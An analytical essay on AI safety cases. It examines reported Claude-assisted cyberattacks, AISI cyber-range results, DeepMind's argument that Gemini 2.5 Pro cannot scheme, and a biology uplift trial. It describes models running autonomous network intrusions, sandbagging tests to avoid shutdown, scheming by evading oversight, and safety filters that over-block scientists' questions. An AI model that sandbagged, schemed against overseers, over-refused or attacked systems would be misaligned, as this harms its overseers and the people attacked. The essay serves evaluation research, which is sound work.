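heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the story "a marketing stunt". It also reports a complaint by another expert, Kevin Beaumont, that Anthropic had published none of the digital traces that would let other people look for the same attackers. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, refuses to believe that attackers can get models to do things "that nobody else can". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that he was being "played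 by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack.

These are good reasons to doubt the figure of 80 to 90%, which nobody outside Anthropic can check, but weaker reasons to doubt that AI models can do this kind of work at all. AISI has since watched newer models attack simulated networks without human help, though this can't confirm what an earlier model did in September 2025. The critics suspect Anthropic of exaggerating its model's abilities, whereas a developer making an inability argument would be tempted to understate them.

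The campaign would not rebut the claim in the worked example, whoever is right about the details, because a state group is not an amateur. No event could show that a model uplifts a well-resourced state, as Goemans and colleagues define uplift, because such a state is already in the highest tier and cannot move up, however much of its work the model does.

The campaign would undercut the choice of risk models. Goemans and colleagues assumed that a model unable to help in the easiest cases probably isn't dangerous in others. But a skilled group may get a lot out of a model too unreliable to guide an amateur, because the group can recognise a made-up password and move on. Goemans and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their framework ignored attacks that AI makes larger or more frequent, and they considered autonomous attacks speculative. For a safety case that did cover state attackers,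 the campaign would also undercut the elicitation if the testers had used simpler software than the group did.

None of this shows that Anthropic had made a false claim. When it announced the campaign, Anthropic said it had recently argued that AI models had become "genuinely useful for cybersecurity operations, both for good and for ill". That is close to the opposite of an inability claim, although Anthropic may have made the argument only after the attacks began. Both threat reports described the company's safeguards as "generally effective". A few successful criminals don't refute this, and outsiders can't test it because they don't know how many attempts the safeguards stopped.

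Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied on inability arguments, stated or unstated. If a developer privately relied on one in 2025, these events may have given it reason to reconsider. The public can't tell, because an unwritten argument has no stated scope or pass mark to compare with the events.

### AISI's simulated networks

Tests under known conditions show more clearly how far models have come. AISI grades its capture-the-flag challenges by the same skill tiers as the template. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved expert-level challenges 73% of the time. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. The template's pass marks are meant to show that a model brings no one up to apprentice level, two tiers below expert. According to AISI, the best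 models could barely complete beginners' tasks two years before this test, so the claim would have been plausible when Goemans and colleagues wrote the template.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It did so in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The range was an easy target in some respects, because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms.

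AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a range with stronger security and no route that the designers had deliberately left open. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

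Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both figures are well within the $1,000 and several weeks that Goemans and colleagues allow a technical non-expert. An amateur couldn't have got this result just by paying for the model, because AISI tested it with the safeguards switched off. That is the right way to test an inability claim, which is about what the model can do without safeguards. The result doesn't settle whether a control claim about the public version is true.

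AISI's results have other limits. No security team was responding to the attack, and some Windows protections were off. A misconfigured router gave the models access to internal systems that they were supposed to break into. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. So the tests do not strictly refute the claim that these models cannot turn an amateur into a threat to the water supply. But a developer cannot use the template to support that claim, because the template requires low scores and leading models no longer get them. The template could still work for a much weaker model.

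Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated how exceptional Mythos Preview was. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that they point to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did about as well on a range of tests. That may be a fair complaint about Anthropic's marketing, but it doesn't help anyone make an inability claim, because it means that at least two models have these abilities.

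### "Cannot" and "cannot reliably"

Mythos Preview's three successes refute the claim that it cannot complete The Last Ones by AISI's methods, despite its seven failures.

"Mythos Preview cannot *reliably* complete The Last Ones" is a claim about a success rate, so it has no definite meaning until someone says what rate counts as reliable. AISI recorded three successes in ten attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. If reliable means 80%, this result strongly supports the claim, because a model with that success rate would do this badly in fewer than one in a thousand sets of ten attempts. If reliable means 50%, such a model would do this badly about 17% of the time, so ten attempts are too few to decide.

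How reassuring "cannot reliably" is depends on the consequences of a failed attempt for the attacker. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, someone who can try five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. On a network with alert defenders, the first failure might end the attack. But an attacker can also spread attempts over many victims, as GTG-1002 did. The group failed against most of its roughly 30 targets, which made it unreliable by most standards, but it still broke into several organisations. A safety case that relies on "cannot reliably" therefore also needs evidence that the consequences of failure would stop attackers from trying again.

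News reports can blur these distinctions. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, AISI found that Mythos Preview "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". But AISI had tested the model only on weakly defended networks, and said that it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the Zero Energy results as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He was right, but a model that could break into only one hardened organisation in five would still be extremely dangerous. There is now little doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on the range itself, where it succeeded in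 all 12 runs. If its true success rate there were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so.

### Under-elicitation

A model's failures are evidence of inability only if the testers gave it a fair chance to succeed. According to Goemans and colleagues, the most thorough testers would improve the prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, write software that lets it work through long tasks, and train it further on examples of success. They would stop only when no known approach could be expected to bring a large improvement.

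How much computing a model may use also matters a great deal. Testers often limit it by the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of hacking tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each. Within that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Once AISI removed the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too. AISI keeps the limit to compare models over time, but says that the limit and its own simple software understate what models can do.

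On The Last Ones, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps form nine milestones, which let testers measure partial progress. This measure is a useful warning for anyone relying on the claim that a model cannot complete the attack. A model that completes half the steps has the same success rate as one that completes none, but it may need only more compute or slightly better software to finish.

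A developer filling in the template could easily set the token limit too low. At the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, 2.5 million tokens cost about $6. The technical non-expert's budget of $1,000 would buy more than 400 million tokens, four times the maximum AISI allowed on The Last Ones. Prices differ between models, but a test that costs a few dollars can't show what an attacker with $1,000 is unable to do.

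The class E can also grow while the model stays the same. GTG-1002 needed its own software to run Claude as a team of agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that anyone can now download attack software that reproduces much of that set-up. A method that only a capable group had in 2025 may therefore have become available to amateurs a year later. Goemans and colleagues recommend watching for new methods and setting the pass marks low, so that some improvement after the tests wouldn't make the model dangerous. Buhl and colleagues' margin for a year's progress in elicitation has the same purpose.

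A model might also sandbag, meaning do badly on a test on purpose, for example to avoid being shut down. Further training on examples of success should reveal an ability that a model is hiding, but Goemans and colleagues note that this training can fail if the examples don't suit the model. In 2024 they thought leading models were very unlikely to be capable of such deception.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are more informative than most because two other models solved the same range. Those successes are a positive control, showing that the range was solvable and that AISI's methods could bring out the ability in at least some models. GPT-5.6 Sol might still succeed with software better suited to it.

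### Checking a demonstration

Before accepting that a demonstration refutes a capability-absence claim, reviewers should check whether it used the version of the model that the claim covers, whether its methods were within the claimed class, whether its success depended on the AI's help, whether the task was as hard as the one the developer ruled out, and whether others can reproduce the result.

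| Check | Ransomware seller | GTG-1002 | Mythos Preview on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same version | Anthropic names none | Anthropic names none | Known to AISI |
| Methods within the class | Yes, if E includes repeated prompting | Only if E includes custom software and a false cover story | Yes, if E includes 100 million tokens |
| AI's contribution | Inferred from how the seller used Claude | Anthropic's estimate, which critics dispute | Clear, since the model worked alone |
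| Equally hard task | For a claim about malware, perhaps; for one about infrastructure, no | Real organisations, which Anthropic does not name | A small network without defenders |
| Reproducible | Not by outsiders | Not by outsiders | 3 successes in 10 attempts |

A model's name doesn't identify its version. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later state of the same model), which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The improvement on that range alone could be luck, since two equally able checkpoints would differ by at least this much in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the older one had got stuck. A success by the newer checkpoint doesn't refute a claim about the older one, but a developer can't replace one with the other and keep the old safety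 case.

Outside a laboratory, the hardest part is usually establishing what the AI contributed. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic tries to judge how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of attacks. It concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and describes lone operators running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That would be strong evidence against the template's claim about the models those operators used. But nobody observed the same people attempting these campaigns without AI, so the comparison is a judgement by Anthropic's investigators.

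The difficulty of the task can change by accident, as it did in Zero Energy because of a misconfigured router. The models' success there refutes a claim that they cannot take over the network when they start inside it without passwords, but not a claim that they cannot get in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

Tentler's objection to the GTG-1002 report is about reproducibility. If only the attackers can get these results, outsiders cannot rule out a mistake or an exaggeration. By Kaur's reasoning, how much a demonstration counts as evidence depends on how likely an error is to survive the checks. That likelihood is hard to estimate when an account rests on one company's private records.

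A report that fails some of these checks can still justify new tests. A model's developer has records that outsiders lack, so it can rerun a criminal's prompts on the same version of the model and compare the results with what people of similar skill achieve without it.

### Monitoring, revision and withdrawal

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists a "through-life process" as a characteristic feature of safety cases in older industries, meaning that people maintain the case for as long as the system is in use. Goemans and colleagues provide for this in three ways. The developer monitors the use of the model and cyberattacks more widely, with help from governments and specialist companies. A revision protocol attached to the safety case sets out how to update it when circumstances change. An emergency protocol describes how to take the model offline quickly if there is evidence that the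 safety case is failing.

In the template, these provisions support the claim about novel attacks, because nobody can test for those in advance. The events of 2025 suggest that the claims about conventional attacks need them just as much. GTG-1002 used conventional techniques and relied overwhelmingly on publicly available hacking tools. The novelty was how much of the work Claude did. A developer who revised the safety case only in response to unfamiliar kinds of attack might have left it unchanged.

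Monitoring was also slow to prevent harm in these cases. The ransomware seller had been active for months before Anthropic published its report, and GTG-1002 had already broken into several organisations before Anthropic finished its investigation. Goemans and colleagues foresaw this defeater, that harm may come faster than the developer can notice and respond. In both cases Anthropic banned the accounts and improved its detection, but did not withdraw the model. That was reasonable for a company relying on safeguards, but banning one user would not have repaired an argument that relied on the model's inability, because others could use the same ability.

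Goemans and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Experiments on uplift may not reproduce the motives and constraints of real attackers. Developers can never be sure that they have listed every important risk, and the template assumes some claims of completeness without supporting them. It also treats each claim as either true or false, although a developer would be more confident of some than of others. Small doubts compound, so if an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

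Goemans and colleagues warn that developers have strong incentives not to use the emergency protocol to shut down a model that people are paying for. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot withdraw it effectively, because other people can keep and redistribute their copies.

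## A compound claim: Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme

Under the cyberattack template, a developer has to show that a model lacks the ability to do one kind of harm. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that their model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. They reasoned that such harm would require both stealth and situational awareness, and that the model lacked at least one of them. If they are right, the developer doesn't need to prove that the model's aims are good, which would be much harder.

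Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues presented the safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. In April 2026, Barrett and colleagues, a team from outside the company, examined it step by step in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

### Tests of stealth and situational awareness

DeepMind's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), defines stealth as the "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms" and situational awareness as the "ability to work out and use relevant details of its deployment setting". Under the safety case, a model would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans to scheme, but only basic situational awareness. Phuong and colleagues set the stealth requirement by analogy with employees, reasoning that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging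 their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

In each of the five stealth challenges, the model has a devious goal and must reach it without raising suspicion. In one, it answers customer support tickets and can resolve more by breaking the company's rules, provided the overseer doesn't notice. The testers compare its score with human scores on the same task. The eleven awareness challenges test whether the model can work out the conditions it is running under and change them. For example, it may have to find and turn off a filter that blocks swear words before it can write an angry email.

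Gemini 2.5 Pro had 50 attempts at each challenge. It failed every attempt at eight of the eleven awareness challenges, which by the rule of three puts its true success rate on each of them below about 6% with 95% confidence. Its best awareness result was 42%, on a challenge that required it to give itself access to more tools. It did badly on three stealth challenges, but succeeded about 44% of the time on Decision Sabotage, which tests whether it can sway a person's decision unnoticed, and about 35% of the time on Oversight Pattern. Both scores were similar to human performance.

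DeepMind therefore had stronger evidence that the model lacked awareness than that it lacked stealth, and the technical report attributes the low risk of severe harm to the model's limited awareness. An outside group that tested an early version found that its ability to scheme was similar to that of other models and too weak to cause a catastrophe.

### How defeat passes through "and" and "or"

Let H mean that the model could cause severe harm by scheming, S that it has top human-level stealth, and A that it has basic situational awareness. With → for "implies", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the argument is:

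1. H → (S ∧ A)
2. ¬S ∨ ¬A
3. Therefore ¬H

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. But different findings damage it in different ways.

| Finding | What it refutes | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The model has one of the abilities | One of the alternatives in premise 2 | Stands if the model lacks the other ability |
| The model has both abilities | Premise 2 | Loses its support, but may still be true |
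| Scheming can cause severe harm without stealth | Premise 1 | Stands only if awareness is still necessary and the model lacks it |
| Scheming can cause severe harm without either ability | Premise 1 | Loses its support, whatever the test results |
| The model causes severe harm by scheming | The conclusion itself | False |

A model with both abilities might still be unable to cause severe harm, because it might lack hacking skills or access to any system important enough. Premise 1 makes the abilities necessary for harm but not sufficient. Showing that a model has both abilities therefore rebuts premise 2 but only undercuts the conclusion.

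Because of the "or" in premise 2, the argument can survive proof that the model has one of the two abilities, though this protection may be weaker than it seems. Suppose the tests make DeepMind 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks awareness. If errors in the two sets of tests are independent, DeepMind can be 99% confident that the model lacks at least one. Proof that the model has stealth would lower that confidence to 90%. But suppose half of the doubt about each ability comes from a single possibility, that the model has both and is deliberately failing all the tests. The initial confidence is then about 95%, and proof of stealth lowers it to about 47%, because whatever hid the stealth may well be hiding the awareness too.

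The reviewers doubt that severe harm requires both abilities. A model with stealth but no awareness might find all the details it needs in its instructions, and one with awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. The reviewers recommend replacing the "or" with an "and", so that the developer must show the model lacks both abilities.

This version needs a weaker first premise, that severe harm requires at least one of the abilities, but the tests must show that the model lacks both. With the same invented figures and independent errors, DeepMind could be only 81% confident of that, and a demonstration of either ability would defeat the argument. Gemini's human-like scores on two stealth challenges would weaken this version much more than the original, which they do little to undermine as long as the model lacks awareness.

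### The external review

The review team's six members each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. Each member first read the paper alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group wouldn't settle on one view too early. Two of them then went through every step of the argument, listed defeaters and criticised each other's lists. The team also worked out its own routes from an AI model to severe harm, and wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the developer's bias in its own favour. DeepMind clarified the main claim at the start and could comment on a draft.

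The reviewers found the safety case unusually explicit about its structure and its possible defeaters. Phuong and colleagues had pointed out that an AI might act faster than its overseers can respond, write code too sophisticated for them to follow, or have more opportunities to do harm than an employee has. But the reviewers found no estimate of these risks and no explanation of why they were acceptable.

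The reviewers judged the paper by the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or intended it only as research. Some of their complaints, such as the lack of a hazard log, are harsh if the paper was only research, but their objections to the argument's premises matter either way.

One of those objections concerns the analogy with employees. A diagram in the safety case includes the claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", and lists "threat modelling and examples" as evidence. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had worked in the past. Since the claim is universal, one counterexample would refute it, and the reviewers offered two they considered "especially clear".

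### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders into the stock market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both changes caused this damage without stealth, because they went through privileged channels and the ordinary controls failed to stop them.

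Whether these events are counterexamples depends first on what "severe harm" means, which the safety case doesn't define. The reviewers therefore chose their own threshold, based partly on New York's law on advanced AI: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. CrowdStrike meets this threshold, but Knight's loss was less than half of $1 billion, so Knight is not a counterexample by the reviewers' own definition.

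In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, DeepMind's Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define severe harms differently, as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They deliberately set no exact threshold. Harms that happen regularly, such as fatal car crashes, don't count, the destruction of humanity does, and society has to decide about everything in between. They also write that ordinary safety practices have made severe harm from human mistakes "extremely unlikely", partly because severe harm is "a very high bar". CrowdStrike's mistake had happened less than a year earlier, so they probably didn't count it as severe harm.

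That is a defensible use of the words, since the outage did not obviously harm humanity as a whole. But without a stated threshold, the claim is as hard to refute as the cyberattack template's claim of no unacceptable risk. A threshold set for humanity may also be useless to a customer. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robotics company that wants to use Gemini 2.5 to write code and will accept losses of no more than $10 million, whereas Knight lost 46 times that amount.

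CrowdStrike and Knight also differ from the safety case in intent, because they made mistakes, while the safety case is about a model that knowingly works against its developer. Read literally, the claim about humans under default oversight covers accidents, so CrowdStrike refutes it at the $1 billion threshold. But in the surrounding text, Phuong and colleagues were discussing sabotage, not accidents.

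The main claim about the model is similarly ambiguous. The diagram's version, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", covers harm by any route, but the text mostly limits the claim to scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind intended the wider claim, on the assumption that oversight would also stop harm that involved no scheming. In the CrowdStrike incident, a harmful change got past ordinary controls without anyone trying to hide it, which bears directly on that assumption.

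The CrowdStrike accident is less directly relevant to scheming. If an employee can crash millions of computers by mistake, a saboteur could presumably do so on purpose and call it a mistake. This might take little stealth, since the damage would be done before anyone investigated. But the accident doesn't show that a saboteur could succeed at will. Companies make so many changes that a bad one occasionally gets through by chance, whereas a saboteur would have to know in advance which fault the checks would miss. The accident therefore weakens the analogy behind the premise that a scheming model needs top human-level stealth, but doesn't refute the premise.

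A better counterexample would be a deliberate, covert and costly act. The reviewers mention one in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale announced that a trader had lost €4.9 billion on unauthorised trades he had concealed, which is well above the $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could still reply that the trader was exceptionally good at concealment. Whether that reply holds depends on how good the bank's controls were.

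Even if all three cases count, they show only that severe harm is possible without top human-level stealth. The people involved knew where they worked and what their jobs were, so the cases give no reason to think that a model without situational awareness could do the same. DeepMind could drop stealth from the argument and rely on the model's lack of situational awareness. The reviewers' objection to that version is hypothetical. They say a model's instructions, tools and permissions might supply whatever it had failed to work out for itself.

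### Weak evidence about a model in use

The reviewers weighed the test results using the reasoning behind a likelihood ratio, but they published grades in words, not numbers, because the probabilities would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked robust top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks and did not reliably show the kind of awareness those tasks measured. They found only weak support for the claims that matter to the safety case, which are that the model lacked the stealth and awareness relevant to real use.

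One reason is that nine of the eleven awareness tests depended on the model realising that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model that understood its situation could also fail them by giving up too soon or using its tools badly. Most tests took place in a single session, whereas a model in use may learn about its surroundings over many sessions, through its memory and the documents people give it.

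The reviewers thought only two of the stealth tests gave much support to DeepMind's claim. One requires the model to hide evidence of what it did, and the other requires it to get forbidden content past an automated monitor. The reviewers considered the model's human-like scores on two challenges weak evidence against the claim. The model was also tested largely on its own, without the tools and software that would surround it in use.

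Sandbagging is a particular problem for this safety case because a scheming model would have good reason to fail a test of scheming, whereas an amateur hacker's chatbot has no obvious reason to fail a test of hacking. The reviewers found no argument or technique in the paper that ruled out sandbagging. Ordinary under-elicitation could also have lowered the scores.

The reviewers also argue that tests of a model's outward behaviour can never give enough assurance where severe harm is possible, because safety engineers in other industries typically look for failure probabilities of around one in a billion. This argument may be correct, but it would count against almost any safety case for a powerful AI model, so their specific criticisms are more useful for judging this one.

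### Stating what would invalidate the case

The reviewers recommend that a safety case explain which observed behaviour would make it invalid. They think this is especially important here because AI developers are trying to give their models many of the abilities that Phuong and colleagues argue are missing. A model that understands its surroundings and plans well is more useful but also better able to scheme. Phuong and colleagues expected their case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but they did not tie that period to any measurable result.

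According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported that this later model did better than its predecessor in tests related to misalignment, but judged it too inconsistent to reach the level of concern. In April 2026 the company added a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, its policy on severe risks. The independent commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that such levels trigger an assessment and countermeasures before a risk becomes critical.

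This partly meets the reviewers' recommendation, but a level defined by the model's abilities only helps detect a failure of premise 2. An outage like CrowdStrike's casts doubt on premise 1 without any change in the model, so a developer would also need to watch for failures of human oversight.

The safety case's reliance on oversight also makes it look more like a control argument than an inability argument, and a customer who buys the model doesn't get DeepMind's overseers with it. In the robotics study, published in August 2026, many defeaters that would have been fatal to an argument based on inability alone mattered less because the case relied mostly on other safeguards. The authors still rated the possibility that an AI could act faster than its overseers as serious.

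## A comparative claim: whether AI models help novices do laboratory biology

A developer that cannot show that its model lacks dangerous knowledge may still argue that the knowledge makes little difference, because people could find it elsewhere. For biological weapons, the usual version of this argument is that the model gives "no significant uplift", meaning that people with the model are not much more able to cause harm than they would be without it. This is a comparative claim. Let p₁ be the probability that a novice with the model completes some task, and p₀ the probability that a similar novice completes it without the model. The claim is

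p₁ / p₀ ≤ k,

where k is the largest ratio the developer considers insignificant.

A rate claim would limit only p₁, the share of novices who succeed with the model, whereas the comparative claim also depends on the share who succeed without it. If half of all novices succeed with the model, the comparative claim is still true as long as half succeed without it. If one in 1,000 succeeds with the model and one in a million without it, the claim is false for any sensible k. A capability-absence claim would be about what the model can do, but a model that explains every step perfectly gives no uplift if a textbook explains the steps equally well.

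Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because the police record human crashes. Nobody keeps a record of people who tried to make a biological weapon without AI and failed, so p₀ has to come from experiments.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks without human guidance. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.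 The staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, and the non-profit Sentinel Bio funded the trial but had no authority over its design.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio p₁/p₀ is 0.79, but with only nine successes its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is consistent with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

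Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates than they saw, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Five participants succeeded without models, so at least 13 of the 77 model users would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant at the 5% level on the one-sided test they used.

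The result is still some evidence. Given nine successes in total, one can calculate how much more likely a split of four and five is if the models make no difference than if they help by a stated amount.

| Models multiply the odds of success by | Success rate with a model, if 6.6% without | Likelihood ratio in favour of no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 17% | 6 |
| 10 | 41% | about 400 |

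The trial nearly rules out a tenfold effect under these conditions but is only very weak evidence against a doubling. A developer could not use it to show that the models gave no significant uplift, unless "significant" meant very large.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one Bayesian analysis. They estimate that access to models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the core sequence by coincidence.) They put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%. Because they hadn't planned this analysis, it deserves less weight than the main result, but other findings also suggest a benefit. In cell culture, the core task at which novices did best, 53 of the 77 model users succeeded, compared with 42 of the 76 others, a difference just short of statistical significance.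 For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model users than of the others reached the step.

So the models probably helped a little. The trial doesn't show how much they would help a real attacker, because it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants had only four hours of training in using AI. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

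### When one success is strong evidence

A newspaper report that a novice had completed the same core sequence with a chatbot's help would not refute "no significant uplift", because the claim allows people with models to succeed. Four of the 77 people in the trial who had a model completed the sequence, and at the unaided rate about five would have done so without one. A single success also can't show whether the model helped, because nobody can watch the same beginner attempt the task for the first time both with and without a model.

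A single success favours uplift by a likelihood ratio of p₁/p₀, where p₁ is the success rate expected if the model helps and p₀ is the rate for unaided novices. Since p₁ cannot exceed 1, the ratio is at most 1/p₀. For the core sequence, that maximum is about 15, and reaching it would require every novice with a model to succeed. The ratio can be much larger for a step that almost no novice can manage alone. If one in 10,000 novices could do it unaided, and one in ten could with a helpful model, a single success would favour uplift by 1,000 to 1.

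It is hard to know that p₀ is so low. If none of the 76 unaided people had completed a step, the rule of three would show only that fewer than about 4% of such novices can do it. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 unaided novices. In practice the figure would come from expert judgement, which was inaccurate in this study. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the unaided group would complete the core sequence, nearly twice the true figure, and cell culture was much easier for beginners than the researchers had expected. In Anthropic's 2024 pilot with eight people, the participants with only the internet also did unexpectedly well on the basic tasks, so the pilot revealed little about uplift (*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, 2025).

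The number of people who tried also matters. If 10,000 novices attempt the step with a model that doesn't help them, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and newspapers will report that success rather than the failures.

The most convincing single case would probably be someone who had failed at a step many times alone, and whose chat records show the model supplying what was missing just before the first success. The earlier failures would give some idea of p₀ for that person, which a report of success alone does not.

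### "We can rule out significant uplift"

A developer can also make a claim about its own evidence. "We can rule out significant uplift" means that the evidence makes p₁/p₀ ≤ k probable enough to rely on. This claim is false whenever the evidence is too weak, even if the model gives no uplift, isn't in use and has harmed nobody. An undercutting defeater for "the model gives no significant uplift" is therefore a rebutting defeater for "we can rule out significant uplift".

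Whether the trial's pooled estimate supports the claim depends on k. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that the models more than double the success rate on a typical task and about a 1% chance that they more than triple it. A developer who wanted 95% confidence could therefore rule out a tripling by those models but not a doubling.

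In May 2025, Anthropic applied a rule of this kind to its model Claude Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that company policy required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that reached a threshold of dangerous ability, and for any model that Anthropic had "not yet determined" to be far enough below that threshold. Anthropic had determined this for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but not for Opus 4, so it released Opus 4 with filters that check questions and answers for help with such weapons, and with stronger protection against theft of the model.

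Anthropic later wrote that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. It described experiments in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Claude without its safeguards, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical failures.

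Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, and the trial by Hong and colleagues, which included Opus 4, found at most a modest effect on laboratory work. This doesn't make Anthropic's decision a mistake, because the company had never claimed that Opus 4 gave significant uplift, and the trial would not have let it rule out such uplift, since the results are compatible with a doubling.

A cautious developer can go on saying "we cannot rule it out" almost indefinitely, while its filters block harmless questions from scientists. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). If a developer stated k and the required confidence in advance, outsiders could tell when the evidence had become good enough.

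### Anthropic's judgements in 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it explains in the system cards (safety reports) published with its models. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of new ones. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company therefore no longer tries to rule out this kind of help with known weapons.

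The harder judgements are about CB-2. In June, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It held its September judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and in November it concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the public gets the same underlying model under the name Fable, with strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

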